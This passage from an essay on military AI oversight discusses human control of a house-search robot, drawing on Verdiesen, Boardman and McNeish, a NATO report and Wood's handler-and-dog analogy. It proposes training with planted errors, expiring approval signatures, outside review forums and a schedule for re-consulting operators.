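The paper acknowledges that the method also leaves nobody able to intervene during the flight. With an armed drone, the forum might learn of a violation only after people had died. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024), a doctoral thesis, gives the inability to intervene after launch as one reason for adding a focus on human oversight to meaningful human control. But limits set before launch are already a form of control, and oversight lets other people find out whether those limits were good.

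### What the British and NATO work adds

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more specific about what can go wrong after a system enters service. They want debriefs to cover how people used the system as well as how well it worked. They also want armed forces to have a way to report lost control, misuse and ethical concerns. They think feedback matters most just after a system enters service, after engineers retrain its model, and when a unit takes it somewhere new.

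They also list six dimensions of control that a team could recheck after each change: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the machine does, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the machine, and the ability to predict its behaviour. In the smoke example, the update damaged only the last two, so a team that checked only the stop button and the response times would have found nothing wrong.

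The paper reports no test of this approach, and its sample requirements leave the thresholds blank for each project to fill in. Boardman and McNeish say that specific methods still need significant work. They warn that people may control each system separately but lose control when several interact, and that reassessing control quickly during an operation will be hard.

Boardman also belonged to the NATO research group that produced *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, dated December 2025. NATO released the report on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. The report identifies 17 approaches, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and organisational training, according to Nordic Defence Sector. It concludes that no single solution suits every system.

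Its "bowtie" model connects control by an individual to the wider system, the organisation and society. Members of the group had set out a version in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). One of their examples is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, to which large numbers of automated trading programs contributed. A firm could have controlled its own program well that day and still had no control over the market. New regulations followed, which no individual trader could have introduced. Similarly, a squad can report that an update made its robots worse, but only the ministry can change a contract that lets the manufacturer install updates without asking.

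The NATO group hopes its 17 approaches will be a basis for further research, so an army shouldn't treat them as a proven programme. The bowtie is mainly useful to a ministry that wants to know which level of the organisation can fix a problem. The British paper will help a unit more, because it names events that should prompt another check.

### What soldiers should practise

Soldiers need to keep practising without the robot. Otherwise they can't take over when it fails, and they may accept a doubtful report from it because searching a room themselves has become slow and unfamiliar. A unit could run one exercise in four without the robot and compare the number of casualties it finds with its earlier results. If the number falls, the soldiers need more practice without the robot.

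Ordinary practice with a reliable robot won't teach soldiers how it fails. If 2% of its reports are wrong, a soldier who sees 50 reports in training has a 36% chance of seeing no errors. The soldier would need to see about 150 reports for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Instructors therefore have to plant errors, and afterwards tell the soldiers how often such errors really occur so that they don't distrust every report.

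The errors should differ from one exercise to the next. If the instructor always cuts the radio link, soldiers will learn to deal with a lost link and little else. Some faults should develop slowly, such as a camera that gets dustier over an hour, because no alarm sounds when the robot stops being reliable.

A briefing before each mission should cover the software version, what has changed since the soldiers last used the robot, and what the robot will do if nobody answers it. Each soldier can then write down where the robot is most likely to fail that day. In the debrief, the soldiers compare these predictions with what happened. This takes a few minutes and gives them practice at predicting the robot's failures. Before anyone replays the recordings, the soldiers should also each say what they believed during the mission, because people easily forget a mistaken belief once they have seen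 the right answer.

Boardman and McNeish want training for everyone involved in deploying and using a system, including commanders. Commanders need to practise a different skill, which is setting limits for situations they haven't seen. An instructor could give a commander a map and an hour to plan, then simulate the mission with a funeral procession or a burst water main added. Afterward, the instructor could show the commander which limits no longer made sense.

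### The handler and the dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers who work with opaque AI should see themselves as handlers rather than users, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. Nobody can look inside a dog's mind, and even a well-trained dog sometimes disobeys. A handler can still work with the dog responsibly, because long training together teaches the handler when the dog is likely to misbehave.

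Under this proposal, future handlers join while engineers are still training the AI. They learn what data the engineers use, see what mistakes the AI makes and how the engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it themselves. On a mission, an officer may order the handler to use the AI, but the handler must judge whether that would be lawful and stop a strike that would endanger too many civilians. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find faults and has a say in any retraining.

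This would give soldiers experience that an ordinary course can't, because engineers have already corrected many of a product's most instructive mistakes by the time soldiers receive it. But Wood only sketches the proposal and reports no trial of it. Wood also expects handlers to develop more reliable "gut feelings", but concedes that familiarity alone may not make someone good at predicting an animal and that some technical knowledge is necessary. The written predictions before each mission would show whether a particular handler's instincts can be trusted.

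Handlers can also grow too fond of their machines. Wood recounts that one bomb-disposal soldier, in tears, brought a damaged robot to the repair shop and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with the software rather than the robot's body, so that they can sacrifice the body without losing their partner.

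That worsens a more basic problem, which is that a manufacturer can replace the software in every copy of a robot overnight, whereas a dog remains the same animal. A handler may then confidently rely on instincts that are wrong for the new version. Wood recognises that a network can spread one AI's mistake across many machines. Involving handlers in retraining is a partial answer, because it works when a few handlers work alongside the engineers but can't work for thousands of handlers when one contractor trains a single model for the whole army.

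An army could deal with this through three rules. Nobody changes the software during a deployment, except to fix a dangerous fault. Each handler tests a new version on their own set of difficult cases before using it on a mission. The unit can go back to the old version.

The difficult cases matter because an overall score can improve even when new errors appear. Suppose the old version got 6 of a handler's 40 recorded rooms wrong and the new version gets 4 wrong, including 3 that the old version got right. The new version makes fewer errors, but most of them are in places where the handler has learned not to look. The handler should train with it again before relying on it.

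One advantage of software over dogs is that copies of the same version tend to share their faults, so a weakness that one handler discovers can go into every other handler's briefing the same day.

### Who signs, and who reviews

Wood holds that a handler is responsible for what the AI does, just as a dog handler is responsible for the dog. This makes it clear whom to ask first, but it could also make the handler the moral crumple zone for decisions that other people took. To prevent this, each decision needs its own signature, and each signature should expire. For the house-search robot, the arrangement might look like this:

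| What someone accepts | Who signs | When the signature expires |
|---|---|---|
| The software version and its known faults | An official outside the project | When the version changes |
| The kinds of mission and place where units may use it | A senior commander | When either changes |
| The limits for one mission, including what the robot does if nobody answers | The mission commander | At the end of the mission |
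| Each soldier's readiness to direct it | The training officer | After six months, or when the version changes |

A mission commander's signature means little if the commander can't refuse to sign. The commander needs the list of known faults, enough time to read it, and permission to leave the robot behind.

Besides the record the requirements already call for, reviewers need to know which software version was running and whether anyone had reported the same fault before. An earlier complaint often changes the focus of the review. If three squads had already complained that the robot missed casualties under tables, the main question is why it was still in use.

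Verdiesen and colleagues use the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, and may face consequences. They don't say who should sit on the forum. If a robot took the wrong staircase, the unit's own debrief is enough. When someone has died, the reviewers should come from outside the chain of command that approved the mission, and they need the power to question the manufacturer as well as the soldiers. They should also publish what they can, so that outsiders don't have to rely on press reports, as they did after the Minab school strike.

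To avoid blaming the last person in the chain, reviewers should first ask who accepted the software, then who chose the mission and who set the limits, and only then what the soldier did. They can also show the recorded situation to ten other trained soldiers, without telling them how it ended, and give them the same number of seconds to decide. If eight make the same decision, punishing the original soldier won't prevent the next accident, but if only one does, the original soldier has more to explain.

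In 2018, an automated Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed a pedestrian. Flemisch and colleagues write that the operator's complacency and the controllability of the car were both central to the investigation. Since people tend to over-rely on a machine that is nearly always right, a replacement driver would have had the same problem.

Soldiers won't report losing control if the report can end their careers, but a forum that never imposes consequences does little to hold anyone accountable. A workable compromise is to protect people who promptly report an honest mistake and discipline those who conceal one or knowingly break a limit. Reports should go to someone other than the soldier's immediate superior, who may have set the limit that failed.

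### When to ask operators again

The values that soldiers and civilians named at the start of the project can also go out of date. Verdiesen and colleagues write that people must revise the norms whenever the context changes. A full workshop after every update would exhaust everyone, so the size of the change should determine how much the team asks:

| What has happened | What the team does |
|---|---|
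| First month in service | Interviews a few soldiers in each role about when they wanted to step in and couldn't |
| An update changes what the robot notices or decides | Repeats the interviews and a short test with planted errors |
| The robot moves to a new country or kind of mission | Reviews whom to ask, and consults people who know the place |
| The robot gains a weapon, or a new power to act alone | Repeats the whole process, from choosing participants to testing |
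| A death, a near miss, or several similar complaints | Stops the use in question, then asks soldiers and residents what the norms overlooked |
| Soldiers refuse far fewer of the robot's reports than they used to | Plants errors to find out why |
| A year has passed with none of these | Asks a sample of soldiers, including newcomers, whether the old priorities still hold |

If soldiers rejected 11% of the robot's reports in the original trial and reject 3% now, either the robot has improved or the soldiers have stopped checking, and only a test with planted errors can show which.

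A short field test can reveal a serious loss of control but can't replace the original trial. If ten soldiers each face one planted error and all ten catch it, up to 26% of operators might still miss such an error, at the usual 95% confidence level. If four of the ten miss it, the unit should stop relying on the robot's reports that day.

The team should be careful when objections fade over time. Soldiers who objected at first to a robot filming people in their bedrooms may no longer mind after a year of watching the footage. They may have learned that the footage saves lives, or they may just have got used to it. The team should show them their original objections and ask what changed their minds. It should also ask new soldiers and people whose homes the robot has searched, since neither group has had a year to get used to the footage.
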